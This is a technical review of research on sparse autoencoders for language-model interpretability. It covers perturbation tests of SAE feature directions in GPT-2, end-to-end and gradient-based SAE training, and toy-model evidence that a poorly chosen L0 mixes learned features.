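The original gap reappeared with the isotropic direction, but with either mixture the average KL was generally much closer to that of the reconstruction. At layer 6, they also compared several SAEs with different L0s. The reconstruction, the cov-random mixture and the real mixture all had similar KL, while the isotropic point had a much lower KL. The size of the error at that layer is therefore enough to explain its effect, once the comparison allows for the directions in which activations vary. This explanation does not require the SAE to have made an unusually harmful mistake or, as the commenter on Gurnee's post had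 suggested, to have found especially sensitive directions.

Braun and colleagues' figures show that the reconstruction error still makes GPT-2 noticeably worse at predicting the next token when the reconstructions are inserted at layer 6. A random perturbation of the same size and covariance would do about as much damage.

The match was looser at some other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim don't know why. The layer-by-layer comparison used a different set of SAEs, which Joseph Bloom released in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. Each layer has its own SAE, so a difference between two layers could come from the SAEs or the layers. The forum version also lists the baseline as a possible cause.

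### Feature directions of local SAEs

In the main comparison, Lee and Heimersheim pushed activations along the feature directions of SAEs with different L0. At every L0, these directions had a larger effect than isotropic random ones, and the effect was larger for sparser SAEs. This ordering held for both local SAEs and SAEs trained to preserve the model's output. They plot mean KL against α but do not state a numerical effect size, so the finding is best read as a ranking.

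Comparing SAE directions with isotropic directions is a weak test, because the cov-random mixture also has a larger effect than isotropic directions, even though it isn't based on learned features. Some dictionaries' directions had a larger effect than the cov-random mixture and others had a smaller one, depending on the type of SAE and its L0. A researcher who tested only one SAE could therefore have concluded either that the model is especially sensitive to SAE directions or that it is less sensitive to them than to random directions with realistic covariance.

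If SAE latents correspond to the features in the error-correction account, a perturbation along one latent should leave the activation plateau at a much shorter length than one spread over many features, whatever the SAE's L0. Directions that change the output less than a random mixture don't fit this prediction. Either many latents in those dictionaries are poor approximations to features, or the model isn't as sensitive to single features as the account implies. Mean KL at a fixed length can't distinguish these explanations.

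In the forum version, Lee adds that latents already active in the context "generally" showed the same pattern, but doesn't plot the result. This partly addresses the bias towards rare latents, since an active latent is more likely to be a common one. It also suggests that the ordering doesn't depend on adding a feature that is absent from the text. Without the curves, though, it's hard to know how closely the two cases agree.

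Lee also raises a simpler explanation for the ordering: the directions of sparser SAEs may lie closer to the axes along which activations vary most. The cov-random mixture doesn't rule this out, because it shows the effect of a typical direction with realistic covariance but doesn't adjust each dictionary for how much activations vary along its own directions.

### Reconstruction errors show the same ordering

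Lee and Heimersheim also took the direction of each SAE's reconstruction error, from x towards x̂, and extended it over the same range of lengths. The curves typically began with a plateau and then rose roughly in a straight line. The curves for local SAEs stayed close to the curve for the cov-random mixture. As with the feature directions, the error of a sparser SAE had a stronger effect at equal length.

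The effect of SAE error directions also grows at lower L0, which makes the main result harder to interpret. An error direction is the part of an activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. It differs from token to token and isn't a candidate for a feature. If a larger effect at lower L0 meant that sparser SAEs had found better features, it would be strange for error directions to show the same pattern. The pattern could instead come from something that affects every direction associated with a sparser SAE, such as a shift towards high-variance axes.

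The errors could also have a cause of their own. Write e = x − x̂ for the part of the activation that the SAE leaves out. The error direction is then −e/‖e‖, so moving along it removes part of x, much as ablation does. In a least-squares reconstruction x̂ is perpendicular to e, and the cosine between the error direction and −x is

‖e‖/‖x‖

with x measured from the SAE's offset. This is the square root of the normalised reconstruction error, so it rises as L0 falls. For Anthropic's three SAEs in the table near the start, the formula gives cosines of about 0.31, 0.40 and 0.50 from densest to sparsest. Shrinkage would increase them further, because it makes the reconstruction too short, and a sparser L1 SAE has a larger penalty.

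Scaling all error directions to length one therefore doesn't make them equivalent. A unit of error from a sparser SAE probably subtracts more of the original activation x, and Lee and Heimersheim's baselines show that subtracting x has a large effect. They don't test whether this explains the ordering of the errors. One could test this by removing the component along x from each error before extending it. If the ordering disappeared, the errors would no longer be a reason to doubt the latents, since a push along an inactive latent's direction doesn't subtract x in this way. If the ordering remained, a common cause would be more likely.

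The errors of sparse SAEs could also matter more for another reason. A dictionary with a lower L0 has to leave out more of the activation, which may include features that the model uses. Its errors would then contain more whole features and less diffuse noise, and a strong effect would be a sign of what the SAE had missed.

### Limits of the comparison

The evidence for the ordering comes mostly from one layer of one small model. Lee and Heimersheim ran other checks, but none repeated the test of feature directions at different L0. The layer 2 check and the 15-million-token rerun covered the baselines, and the comparison across layers covered reconstructions. More tokens would reduce the noise in each curve but would not increase the number of SAEs compared.

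The curves are also averages over tokens and randomly chosen latents, which hides the spread. KL can't fall below zero but has no upper limit, so a few latents can dominate the mean. If 95 of 100 latents produce a KL of 0.1 and the other five produce 2.1, the mean is 0.2, the same as if all 100 produced 0.2. A sparser SAE could have a higher mean because most of its directions are stronger or because a few are very strong, and these explanations would imply different things about the quality of a typical latent.

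Lee and Heimersheim say their main limitation is that they rely on means. When they looked at some individual curves, the two mixtures generally changed the output more than isotropic directions did, but less clearly than the averages suggested. The experiment by Giglemiani and colleagues gives an idea of how much spread to expect. Their average gap between real and random targets, a perturbation length of 5.7, was only slightly larger than the standard deviation within each group. In their main results, they measured distance after the last layer instead of KL because KL plots tend to obscure plateaus. A mean KL curve can therefore hide both how much latents differ and where each one leaves its plateau.

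Finally, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of L0. Braun and colleagues lowered L0 by raising λ, which also reduced the number of alive latents and increased the loss. Of the two SAEs in the table, the one with lower L0 has about 5,000 fewer alive latents. If the missing latents tended to have weak effects, the average over the remaining ones would rise even if no direction had changed. Random variation between training runs is a less likely cause, because Braun and colleagues found that local SAEs trained from different random seeds learn similar directions. Lee and Heimersheim don't claim to know the cause, and in the forum version they leave the question for future work.

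### Later tests on larger models

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication that varies L0 on a newer model. The closest later studies compare SAE directions with other directions but don't vary the SAE's sparsity.

*Finding features in Transformers*, a preliminary research update, describes such a test on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 1.7B. The researchers rotated activations at an early layer and measured how far the activations near the end of the model moved. For each of ten prompts, they pushed along the directions of the ten SAE latents that activated most strongly. They compared these latent directions with contrastive directions, such as one from English to Mandarin, and with differences between activations on random web texts, which are essentially real mixtures.

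The contrastive directions left the plateau much sooner than the others. In most cases, the SAE directions behaved much like the random ones. Latents picked at random from the dictionary and latents that activate strongly on the other language gave similar results. In further checks on Gemma, the contrastive directions also stood out when the researchers measured KL, when they added the direction instead of rotating towards it, and when they perturbed layer 8 instead of layer 2.

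The update presents its SAE result as confirmation of Lee and Heimersheim, and as evidence that SAEs don't find the features a model computes with. The result does confirm that SAE directions have no large, consistent advantage over a realistic random baseline. But in GPT-2 the comparison with that baseline depended on L0, so a test at one sparsity level can't show that SAE directions in general lack an advantage. The contrastive directions are the closest thing so far to the positive baseline that Lee wanted. They show that mixtures are not an upper limit on sensitivity, and that some meaningful directions produce a much earlier response.

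Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found weaker evidence, also in layer 2 of Gemma 2 9B, that the model responds differently to some SAE directions. Their exponent p exceeds 2 when two directions are each more effective than mixtures of them. It averaged 2.28 (95% confidence interval 2.14 to 2.47) for pairs of highly active SAE latents and 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) for directions built by averaging differences between randomly paired activations.

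The two findings are compatible because Lee and Heimersheim's ordering concerns how sensitive the model is to each direction on its own, which p leaves out. A latent's direction can need as long a push as a random direction and still have more effect than an equal mixture of that latent and another. A larger effect at lower L0 therefore doesn't imply a higher p, and an SAE whose directions have weaker effects could still have latents that affect the model more than their mixtures do.

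## Autoencoders trained with the model's output in view

Lee and Heimersheim compared local SAEs, which learn only to reconstruct activations, with SAEs trained to preserve the model's predictions. Directions from the output-trained SAEs affected those predictions no more strongly than directions from the local SAEs, and one kind of output-trained SAE had the weakest effects of all. They had expected the output-trained SAEs to have stronger effects, as they should if a large effect on predictions shows that a direction matters to the model.

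### End-to-end SAEs

The reconstruction loss of a local SAE treats all errors of the same length alike. The SAE may therefore spend latents on patterns that are common in the text but hardly affect the predictions, and leave out small components that affect them a lot. Braun and colleagues designed end-to-end SAEs to avoid this. They put the reconstruction x̂ into the model in place of x, run the remaining layers, and compare the resulting next-token distribution ŷ with the original distribution y. The loss is

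KL(ŷ, y) + φ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

where φ is the weight of the sparsity penalty. The model's own weights stay fixed, and no term requires x̂ to be close to x.

An SAE trained this way could produce the right predictions by the wrong route, if its reconstructions set off computations in later layers that the model doesn't normally use on that text. Braun and colleagues therefore trained a second version, the downstream SAE, which also has to match the activations of the later layers. For an SAE at layer l of a model with L layers, the loss is

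KL(ŷ, y) + φ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) + β/(L − l) Σₖ ‖x̂ₖ − xₖ‖²

where the last sum runs over the layers after l, and x̂ₖ and xₖ are the activations at layer k with and without the SAE in place. Even this version has no reconstruction term at the SAE's own layer.

The table compares three SAEs for layer 6 of GPT-2 small that damage the model's predictions by similar amounts. The last column leaves out the first token of each text, whose activation has an unusually large norm.

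| SAE | L0 | Alive latents | Rise in the model's loss | Length of x̂ relative to x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | about 26,000 | 0.145 | 0.92 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | about 22,000 | 0.144 | 0.31 |
| Downstream | 36.8 | about 15,000 | 0.125 | 0.56 |

The end-to-end SAE needs only 40% as many active latents as the local SAE to do as well, and the downstream SAE does slightly better than the local one with about half as many. The end-to-end SAE also needs fewer at layer 2 (33.4 against 73.5) and layer 10 (62.3 against 162.7). It also raises the loss less when the L0s are similar. At layer 6, an end-to-end SAE with an L0 of 39.7 raises the loss by 0.099, while a local SAE with an L0 of 42.8 raises it by 0.228. End-to-end training takes two to three and a half times as long as local training.

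However, an SAE can preserve the model's predictions while changing the computation that produces them. With an end-to-end SAE, the activations in later layers differ from the original ones much more than they do with a local SAE. With a downstream SAE, they differ about as much as with a local one. End-to-end SAEs trained from different random seeds also learn quite different directions, unlike the other two kinds. Evidently, many different dictionaries can produce nearly the same output, and they can't all consist of the model's own features.

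### The comparison of feature directions

Lee and Heimersheim applied their main test to one SAE of each kind at layer 6, with L0s of 30.9 (local), 27.5 (end-to-end) and 31.4 (downstream). The end-to-end directions changed the predictions least. Local directions had a larger effect than downstream ones for short pushes, but the difference shrank as the pushes got longer. The small differences in L0 can't explain why the end-to-end directions had the least effect, because lower L0 went with larger effects within each kind, and the end-to-end SAE had the lowest L0.

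Lee and Heimersheim warn that equal L0 may not be a fair basis for comparison, because an end-to-end SAE preserves more of the model's performance than a local SAE with the same L0. If the SAEs were matched on performance instead, the end-to-end SAE would be compared with a local SAE with an L0 of about 69. Going by the trend among local SAEs, that SAE's directions would be weaker than those of the local SAE with an L0 of 30.9, so the gap would shrink and might even reverse. The experiment is therefore good evidence that end-to-end training doesn't strengthen directions at a given L0, but it doesn't show whether the same is true at a given level of performance.

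Lee and Heimersheim propose that end-to-end directions have weaker effects because they are more isotropic, meaning spread more evenly over activation space. Isotropic random directions have weak effects, so a dictionary that resembles them should too. As evidence, they cite Braun and colleagues, who measured the cosine similarity between each latent's direction and its nearest neighbor in the same dictionary. The average similarity in the local SAE was 0.166 higher than in the end-to-end SAE and 0.04 higher than in the downstream SAE.

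Braun and colleagues had interpreted the same measurement as favorable to end-to-end training. Local SAEs often split one concept among several latents with similar directions, such as separate latents for "by" in "led by", "killed by" and "Posted by", and lower similarity suggests less splitting. The two readings are compatible, but the measurement doesn't establish either. It shows how far apart the directions are, not whether they lie along axes where real activations vary little. Well-separated directions could all lie in the high-variance part of the space.

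High variance along an axis is also an imperfect guide to how much the model uses it. At layer 10, Braun and colleagues found a group of 593 local latents, but only two downstream ones, that point away from the axis of greatest variance. When they replaced the component along that axis with its value from another text, at every position but the first, the model's output changed by a KL of only 0.01, less than for any of the next 29 axes. The downstream SAE mostly ignored this component. Much of the variance along this axis comes from the first position, so swapping values elsewhere may have been a small change. Still, an SAE that ignores such an axis loses few directions with strong effects on the output. The isotropy explanation requires the end-to-end directions to lie along axes to which the model is insensitive, which neither paper measures directly.

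### How weak directions can preserve the output

The KL loss applies to the whole reconstruction, whereas the perturbation test applies to one direction at a time, so two latents can have the same KL loss but different effects when perturbed. Suppose the predictions depend only on the first coordinate of a two-dimensional activation, and x = (3, 4). A latent with direction (1, 0) and activation 3 gives the reconstruction (3, 0), and a latent with direction (0.6, −0.8) and activation 5 gives (3, −4). Both reconstructions preserve the predictions exactly, although the second lies 8 units from x. The KL loss is therefore zero for both and doesn't distinguish between them. But a push along the second direction changes the first coordinate by only 0.6 times the push's length, so for short pushes its KL is 36% of the first direction's.

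The sparsity penalty does favour the stronger direction, because it charges 3 for the first latent and 5 for the second. End-to-end training thus has some pressure towards strong directions. But there is another way to lower the penalty. Each part of a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before using it, a step called layer normalisation. An SAE can therefore shrink all its activations together without changing much of what the next layers receive. Braun and colleagues give this as the reason that end-to-end reconstructions can be so short and still produce similar outputs. (The shrinking isn't free, because later layers add their outputs to a shorter vector than usual.)

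Because of this shrinking, the SAE also learns its directions at a smaller scale than Lee and Heimersheim use to test them. If a reconstruction is 31% as long as the original activation, a latent's contribution can be about a third as large and still make the same relative change. Training does not require the direction to have a strong effect when an experimenter adds it to the full-length activation.

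In the forum version, Lee goes further and suggests that end-to-end SAEs lower the KL by exploiting space outside the range of typical activations, which may be the opposite of what one wants from a feature. The short reconstructions, the large differences in later layers and the instability between seeds all fit this suggestion. It applies less clearly to downstream SAEs, which must also reproduce the later activations.

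### Error curves that stay low

In Lee and Heimersheim's tests, the error curves of end-to-end and downstream SAEs stayed low until a length of about 50 and then rose steeply, whereas those of local SAEs followed the cov-random mixture.

The training probably produces this shape. An end-to-end reconstruction is about 31% as long as the original activation, so the error must be at least 69% as long. A typical activation at this layer has a length of 58, by the earlier rough estimate, so the error is at least 40 long. The training loss keeps the KL low at the end of that error, where x̂ lies, but doesn't directly control it further out, so a low curve followed by a steep rise near 50 is roughly what one would expect. A long plateau along a direction can therefore reflect what an SAE learned to do with its errors, and need not show that the direction is meaningless to the model.

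The effect of L0 on these curves is less clear. For perturbations longer than 70, lower L0 goes with a larger KL. For lengths below 50, the paper first says that this ordering reverses, then says that it stays the same except for the end-to-end SAEs at L0 21.0 and 27.5. The forum version repeats the contradiction. It adds that the "inversion" disappears for end-to-end SAEs when distance after the last layer replaces KL, and it names the KL objective as the suspected cause. That passage makes sense only if the ordering does reverse, so the second description is more likely the mistake. Still, the ordering at short lengths is too uncertain to support any argument about L0.

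### Selecting latents by their gradients

Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, used the model's output in another way. Their gradient SAEs keep the ordinary reconstruction loss but change how a TopK SAE selects its latents. Instead of ranking latents by encoder value zᵢ alone, a gradient SAE keeps the k latents with the largest

zᵢ + β zᵢ |dᵢ · ∇L|

where ∇L is the gradient of the model's next-token loss with respect to the activation. The product zᵢ |dᵢ · ∇L| estimates how much the loss would change if the latent were switched off. With β = 10⁵ and a derivative of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, about the average in their measurements, the score is 3.5 times zᵢ. A latent with an encoder value of 2 then scores 7 and beats a latent with a value of 5 but no effect on the loss. The selected latents keep their original values, and only they receive updates, so the dictionary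 develops around directions that influence the loss.

Olmo and colleagues tested the result on GPT-2 small at an L0 of 32. For each latent, they found the vocabulary tokens its decoder vector points towards most, added that vector, scaled to a chosen length, to the model's activations, and measured how much those tokens rose in probability. The average rise was more than five times as large for gradient SAEs as for TopK SAEs. Human raters judged the two kinds of latent about equally interpretable.

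However, the strongest latents had about the same effect in both SAEs. At layer 7, with a push of length 50, the mean effect differed mainly because fewer of the gradient SAE's latents failed to affect their associated tokens. An SAE's mean effect can therefore rise even if its best directions don't improve.

The steering gain is also distinct from a gain in KL, which counts changes to all tokens. Gradient SAEs shifted less probability onto the other tokens, with 0.73 for an example "AI" latent compared with 0.90 for the corresponding TopK latent. A more precise direction could therefore have a smaller effect size, measured by KL, than a less precise one. The test also favours latents that point directly at particular output tokens over latents that act through several later layers.

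Olmo and colleagues' measurements fit poorly with Lee and Heimersheim's result. They sampled 30 latents from each of the least, moderately and most clustered parts of every layer 7 dictionary, and measured how fast the loss changes for a very small step along each latent's direction.

| SAE | Least clustered | Middle | Most clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.07 | 2.54 | 2.86 |
| TopK | 2.19 | 2.31 | 2.37 |
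| End-to-end | 2.22 | 2.50 | 3.43 |

The values are average absolute derivatives, in units of 10⁻⁵. The end-to-end directions are at least as influential as the TopK ones in every column, whereas Lee and Heimersheim found end-to-end directions less influential than local ones. The SAEs differ in type, layer and amount of training (about 14 million tokens here), so the two results don't contradict each other outright. The measurements also differ, since a derivative describes the effect of an extremely short push, and Olmo and colleagues concede that on an activation plateau it may not predict the effect of a longer one. The table gives the isotropy explanation some support, because in the end-to-end SAE the more tightly clustered directions have clearly larger derivatives.

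*Beyond Input Activations* (2025) uses output gradients to identify influential latents in SAEs that are already trained. Its experiments indicate that latents with high activations don't reliably have a strong influence on the output. Gradient SAEs try to correct this mismatch during training.

### Later work on output-based training

Output-based training now takes much less compute. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on reconstruction alone and added a KL term only for the last 25 million tokens. This closed 20–50% of the gap between the model's normal loss and its loss with the reconstruction inserted. On Gemma 2 2B, the method matched or beat using both terms throughout training when L0 was 40, 80 or 160, but did worse when it was 20. This suggests that training on the output from early on matters most for very sparse SAEs, although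 Karvonen notes that the short run hadn't fully converged at an L0 of 20.

A rank-2 update to the SAE's weights achieved more than half of the improvement. In the decoder, such an update can move every latent's direction only within the same two-dimensional space, so it can do little to improve each direction separately. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) adapted the language model and left the SAE unchanged, which Karvonen reports gives similar gains. Much of the benefit of output-based training can therefore come from correcting a shared error, with little or no change to the dictionary.

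Preserving the output better doesn't guarantee more useful latents either. Karvonen trained fully end-to-end SAEs with a reconstruction term, which Braun and colleagues' original version lacked. These SAEs had losses similar to those of the briefly fine-tuned SAEs, but scored notably lower on several tests in SAEBench, a set of SAE evaluations, including tests of whether changing selected latents alters one attribute of a text and leaves related ones alone. Karvonen suggests that the latents may be worse because end-to-end training can't shuffle activations from different texts, or that the model's real features may be more entangled than the latents that score well on these tests.

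In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) examine a simpler case in which the true directions are known. They study the final linear step that turns activations into output scores. If this step multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, an error along the first counts 10,000 times as much as an equal error along the second for an SAE trained on the scores. They generated artificial data from 16 known directions, two active at a time, and trained SAEs with and without this weighting. They measured recovery by the average cosine similarity between learned and true directions.

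When the data were sparse combinations of directions before the weighting, SAEs trained without the weighting scored 0.84 and SAEs trained with it scored 0.50. When the data were sparse combinations after the weighting, SAEs trained without it scored 0.48 and SAEs trained with it scored 0.84. On three real language models, the SAEs trained with the weighting reconstructed the output scores better in 17 of 18 settings, and those trained without it reconstructed the unweighted activations better in all 18. Which kind of training recovers the underlying directions depends on whether the data are sparse combinations before or after the weighting, and this is unknown for real models.

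## Toy models in which too low an L0 mixes features

*The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, a forum post on the research behind *Sparse but Wrong*, argues that lowering an SAE's L0 can move its latents' directions further from the model's features. The post describes the opposing assumption as common, namely that a lower L0 only limits how many latents are active and leaves their directions at least as close to the features. If this is right, Lee and Heimersheim's finding that GPT-2 responds more strongly to the directions of sparser SAEs is not enough to show that a sparser SAE is worth its worse reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested the common assumption on artificial data, where they knew the true features and could compare every latent with them.

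### Five features and an L0 of 1.8

The smallest model has five features with perpendicular directions in a 20-dimensional space. Each input is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's strength. Each feature is active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0, the average number of active features per input, is 5 × 0.4 = 2. One feature, f₀, has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another.

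A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions exactly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then started another SAE from the correct solution and trained it at an L0 of 1.8, so a bad starting point could not explain any change. The latents for f₁ to f₄ each acquired a positive component of f₀, but no component of one another's directions. When the correlation was −0.4 instead, they acquired a negative component of f₀.

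At an L0 of 1.8, the SAE can't always use a latent for f₀ when f₀ is active. Because f₀ is more likely than usual to be active when f₁ is, including a little of f₀ in the latent for f₁ reduces the error on average. The amount of mixing depended on the strength of the correlation, and there was none at zero correlation. Mixing also increased as L0 fell from 2 to 1.7, and below 1.7 the latents hardly resembled the true features.

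Negative mixing could be common in language models, because most pairs of concepts rarely appear together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative component of "Harry Potter". Such a component has no sensible meaning, and the model may not use the negative of a feature's direction for anything.

### Why mixing reduces the error

A calculation from their paper shows the effect with two features and one active latent. In it, f₁ is active alone on 40% of inputs, f₁ and f₂ are active together on another 40%, and neither is active on the remaining 20%. Both features have a strength of 1 when active. The table compares a latent along f₁ with a latent along 0.6f₁ + 0.4f₂, scaled to length one.

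| Input | Probability | Squared error, latent along f₁ | Squared error, mixed latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ alone | 0.4 | 0 | 0.308 |
| f₁ and f₂ | 0.4 | 1 | 0.077 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.4 | 0.154 |

The mixed latent makes a small error on most inputs, while the correct one makes a large error on 40% of them. Because f₂ never appears alone in this example, an SAE could reach zero error with one latent for f₁ and another for f₁ + f₂, even though it would have no latent for f₂ itself.

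Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove two theorems about such cases. Both assume perpendicular features, an SAE without offsets, and an encoder that uses the same vectors as the decoder. In the first, two features sometimes occur together, and the SAE has two latents but can activate only one at a time. The SAE with the lowest expected squared error then mixes the features.

The second theorem covers any number of features, with one latent for each and TopK selection. Suppose that on some inputs latent i is active while another active feature, j, is left out. Adding a small amount ε of feature j to latent i then changes the expected error by about

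−2ε P E[mᵢmⱼ]

where P is the probability of such an input and E[mᵢmⱼ] is the average product of the two features' strengths on those inputs. Since strengths are positive, the error falls. The correct dictionary is therefore not even a local minimum, and training will move away from it.

The second theorem shows that leaving out active features causes mixing, but it doesn't identify the average L0 at which mixing stops. Its condition holds whenever any input has more than k active features, which can happen even when k equals the true L0. If the five features in the small model were independent, 32% of inputs would have three or more active, so the theorem would imply mixing in a TopK SAE with k = 2. BatchTopK can avoid this mixing by using more latents on some inputs than on others.

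The theorem also predicts positive mixing whenever two features sometimes occur together, even if they are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. The experiments found no mixing for uncorrelated features and negative mixing for negatively correlated ones. This is probably because ordinary SAEs have an offset, which can supply the average amount of f₀. A latent then only has to correct for f₀ being more or less common than usual when that latent is active.

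### A correct dictionary with a larger error

The larger toy model has 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random positive and negative correlations, and a true L0 of 11. An SAE with 50 latents and an L0 of 11 learned every feature. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features, and the latents for common features were affected most.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also built an SAE from the true directions and restricted it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE. An error of about 4.88 is expected for the SAE with the true directions, because it has to leave out about six of the 11 active features. It leaves out the weakest, and all the strengths are close to 1, so each omission adds about 0.8 to the squared error. The trained SAE has a smaller error because its latents mix features.

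This undermines a standard way of comparing SAEs, in which researchers plot reconstruction error against L0 and usually prefer the method with the lower curve. In this toy model, the correct dictionary has a larger error than the trained SAEs at every L0 below 11. Even at an L0 of 1, where the trained latents are almost unrelated to the true features, the trained SAE has the smaller error. A method that found the correct dictionary would therefore look worse unless researchers tested it at a high enough L0. Likewise, the increase in error in Anthropic's trade-off table may be only part of the harm from a lower L0, because the directions may also have become worse.

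*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found a similar conflict in a much larger artificial dataset with 16,384 features. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which select their latents one after another, had the best reconstruction but matched the true features poorly. Matryoshka SAEs, which also have to reconstruct the input using only the first part of the dictionary, matched the true features best but reconstructed poorly. Stronger correlations between features improved reconstruction and made the latents slightly less accurate at detecting features.

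### When L0 is too high

Too high an L0 also produces mixtures, but for a different reason. An SAE that can use more latents than an input needs can reconstruct that input perfectly in several ways. For example, it can reconstruct f₁ by adding equal amounts of f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂. This takes two latents instead of one, but a BatchTopK SAE's loss doesn't penalise the extra latent. At an L0 of 18, the SAE in the 50-feature model still learned many correct latents alongside the mixtures.

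An earlier post, *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, describes how SAEs fail when L0 is too low or too high, using a toy model with 20 features and a true L0 of 5. At an L0 of 4, the SAE mixed the shared correlated feature into all the other latents. At 6, some latents were slightly wrong but did not show this pattern, and at 8 most were badly wrong. Too high an L0 damaged the latents for rare features most, while too low an L0 damaged the latents for common features.

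The effects of training at too low an L0 were also harder to undo than those of training at too high an L0. In the 50-feature model, an SAE that started at an L0 of 20 and gradually moved to 11 learned the correct features, but one that started at 2 still had many wrong latents after reaching 11. If real SAEs behave the same way, starting with too many active latents is safer than starting with too few.

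The post also describes a way to recover the features without training at the true L0. The SAE minimised the sum of two reconstruction errors, one with an L0 of 4 and one with an L0 of 8. When the error at an L0 of 8 had 20 times the weight of the other, the SAE learned all 20 features correctly. With equal weights, some mixing remained.

### Looking for mixing in the decoder

In a real language model nobody knows the true features, so researchers need a sign of mixing that doesn't depend on them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose the average absolute cosine similarity between decoder vectors. For a dictionary of h latents,

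c_dec = 2/(h(h − 1)) Σ |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)|

where the sum runs over all pairs of latents. If several latents absorb part of the same feature, their vectors become more alike. For example, two latents for perpendicular features have a cosine of zero, but if each also contains a component of 0.3 along the same third feature, their cosine is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

In the 50-feature model, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11 for both BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs. JumpReLU training also tended to settle near an L0 of 11 over a wide range of penalty coefficients.

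The right L0 depends on the size of the dictionary as well as on the data. An SAE with 25 latents for the 50 features can at best represent the 25 most common features, which have a combined L0 of 7.6. c_dec was lowest at that L0, but the latents still contained parts of the features that had no latent of their own.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents at many L0s on Gemma 2 2B and on Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. They compared c_dec with results on more than 100 sparse probing tasks, which measure how well a simple classifier can recognise a property of a text, such as its language, from a few latents.

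At layer 5 of Gemma and layer 7 of Llama, c_dec rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and probing worked best just before that rise. At layer 12 of Gemma, c_dec was lowest at an L0 of around 200 for BatchTopK SAEs and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU SAEs. Probing again worked best near the point where c_dec began to rise.

The agreement weakened at high L0. In Gemma's layer 5, c_dec was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 that included its minimum, so it couldn't identify a precise optimum. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend c_dec mainly for ruling out clearly wrong values, especially ones that are too low. They also tried using c_dec to adjust L0 automatically during training, which worked well in toy models but needed a lot of tuning in language models.

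The best L0 may differ between latents. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso projected activations onto the decoder vectors at layer 12 of Gemma, most projections were closer to zero at an L0 of 750 than at 200, which suggests less mixing. But a separate group of large projections also appeared at 750. They suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and still too low for others. This could also explain why JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each latent, did much better than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0.

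Sparse probing is a limited check on feature directions because it uses the SAE's encoder but not its decoder. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) shuffled the decoder vectors of a Gemma SAE so that each latent had another latent's direction, and probing accuracy only fell from 0.858 to 0.857. A peak in probing accuracy near an L0 of 200 therefore doesn't directly show that the feature directions, which Lee and Heimersheim tested, are best at that L0.

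The evidence from probing still has some value, because on artificial data the SAEs that scored well also tended to have decoders closer to the true directions. However, the encoder and decoder can have different optimal L0s. In Chanin's artificial data, decoders still matched the true directions well at high L0, but the accuracy with which latents detected their features usually peaked and then fell as L0 increased.

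### Are most SAEs too sparse?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in common use have too low an L0. They found that most public SAEs on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAE latents, have an L0 below 100, whereas they estimate that the right L0 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is 200 to 250. But the public SAEs differ in model, layer and dictionary size, and any of these could change the right L0. The survey makes their claim plausible, but confirming it would require testing each kind of SAE separately.

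They also suspect that low L0 helps explain the disappointing results of steering with SAE latents. If a latent mixes several features, adding its direction could activate combinations that the model never sees in training, such as a token that represents a dog, a cat and a fish at once. They didn't run steering experiments to test this.

The consequences for the GPT-2 experiment are uncertain too. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't estimate the right L0 for GPT-2 small, and they studied BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, whereas Lee and Heimersheim's SAEs had an L1 penalty. If the right L0 for GPT-2 were also near 200, the SAEs with an L0 of about 30 would be far too sparse, and their stronger directions would probably be mixtures. This hasn't been shown, but we can no longer assume that their directions are at least as good as those of denser SAEs.

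### Matching the true L0 may not be enough

Other work with artificial data suggests that an SAE with the right L0 can still miss most of the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test with 3,200 features in only 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. The SAEs had a matching 3,200 latents and L0 of 20, but three of the four types recovered only 7–9% of the true features, while explaining about 71% of the variance. The failure may come from heavy superposition, because the features overlap far more than in the 50-feature model, where they are perpendicular.

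The SynthSAEBench data are closer to the conditions in a language model. They have 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and a true L0 of 34. The SAEs trained on them had 4,096 latents and L0s from 15 to 45, and none recovered the features perfectly. At higher L0s, latents missed fewer occurrences of their features but activated more often when the features were absent. The F1 score combines these two kinds of error. The best SAEs scored about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for classifiers trained directly on the known features. Part of this gap may arise because the SAEs have fewer latents than there are features, so they can't represent every feature separately at any L0.

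A more basic objection is that a real model may not have one correct dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared between runs. Wrong L0s could be one cause, but the low overlap could also mean that many different dictionaries describe the activations about equally well. In that case, a low c_dec would show that the latents are well separated, but not that they match the model's features.

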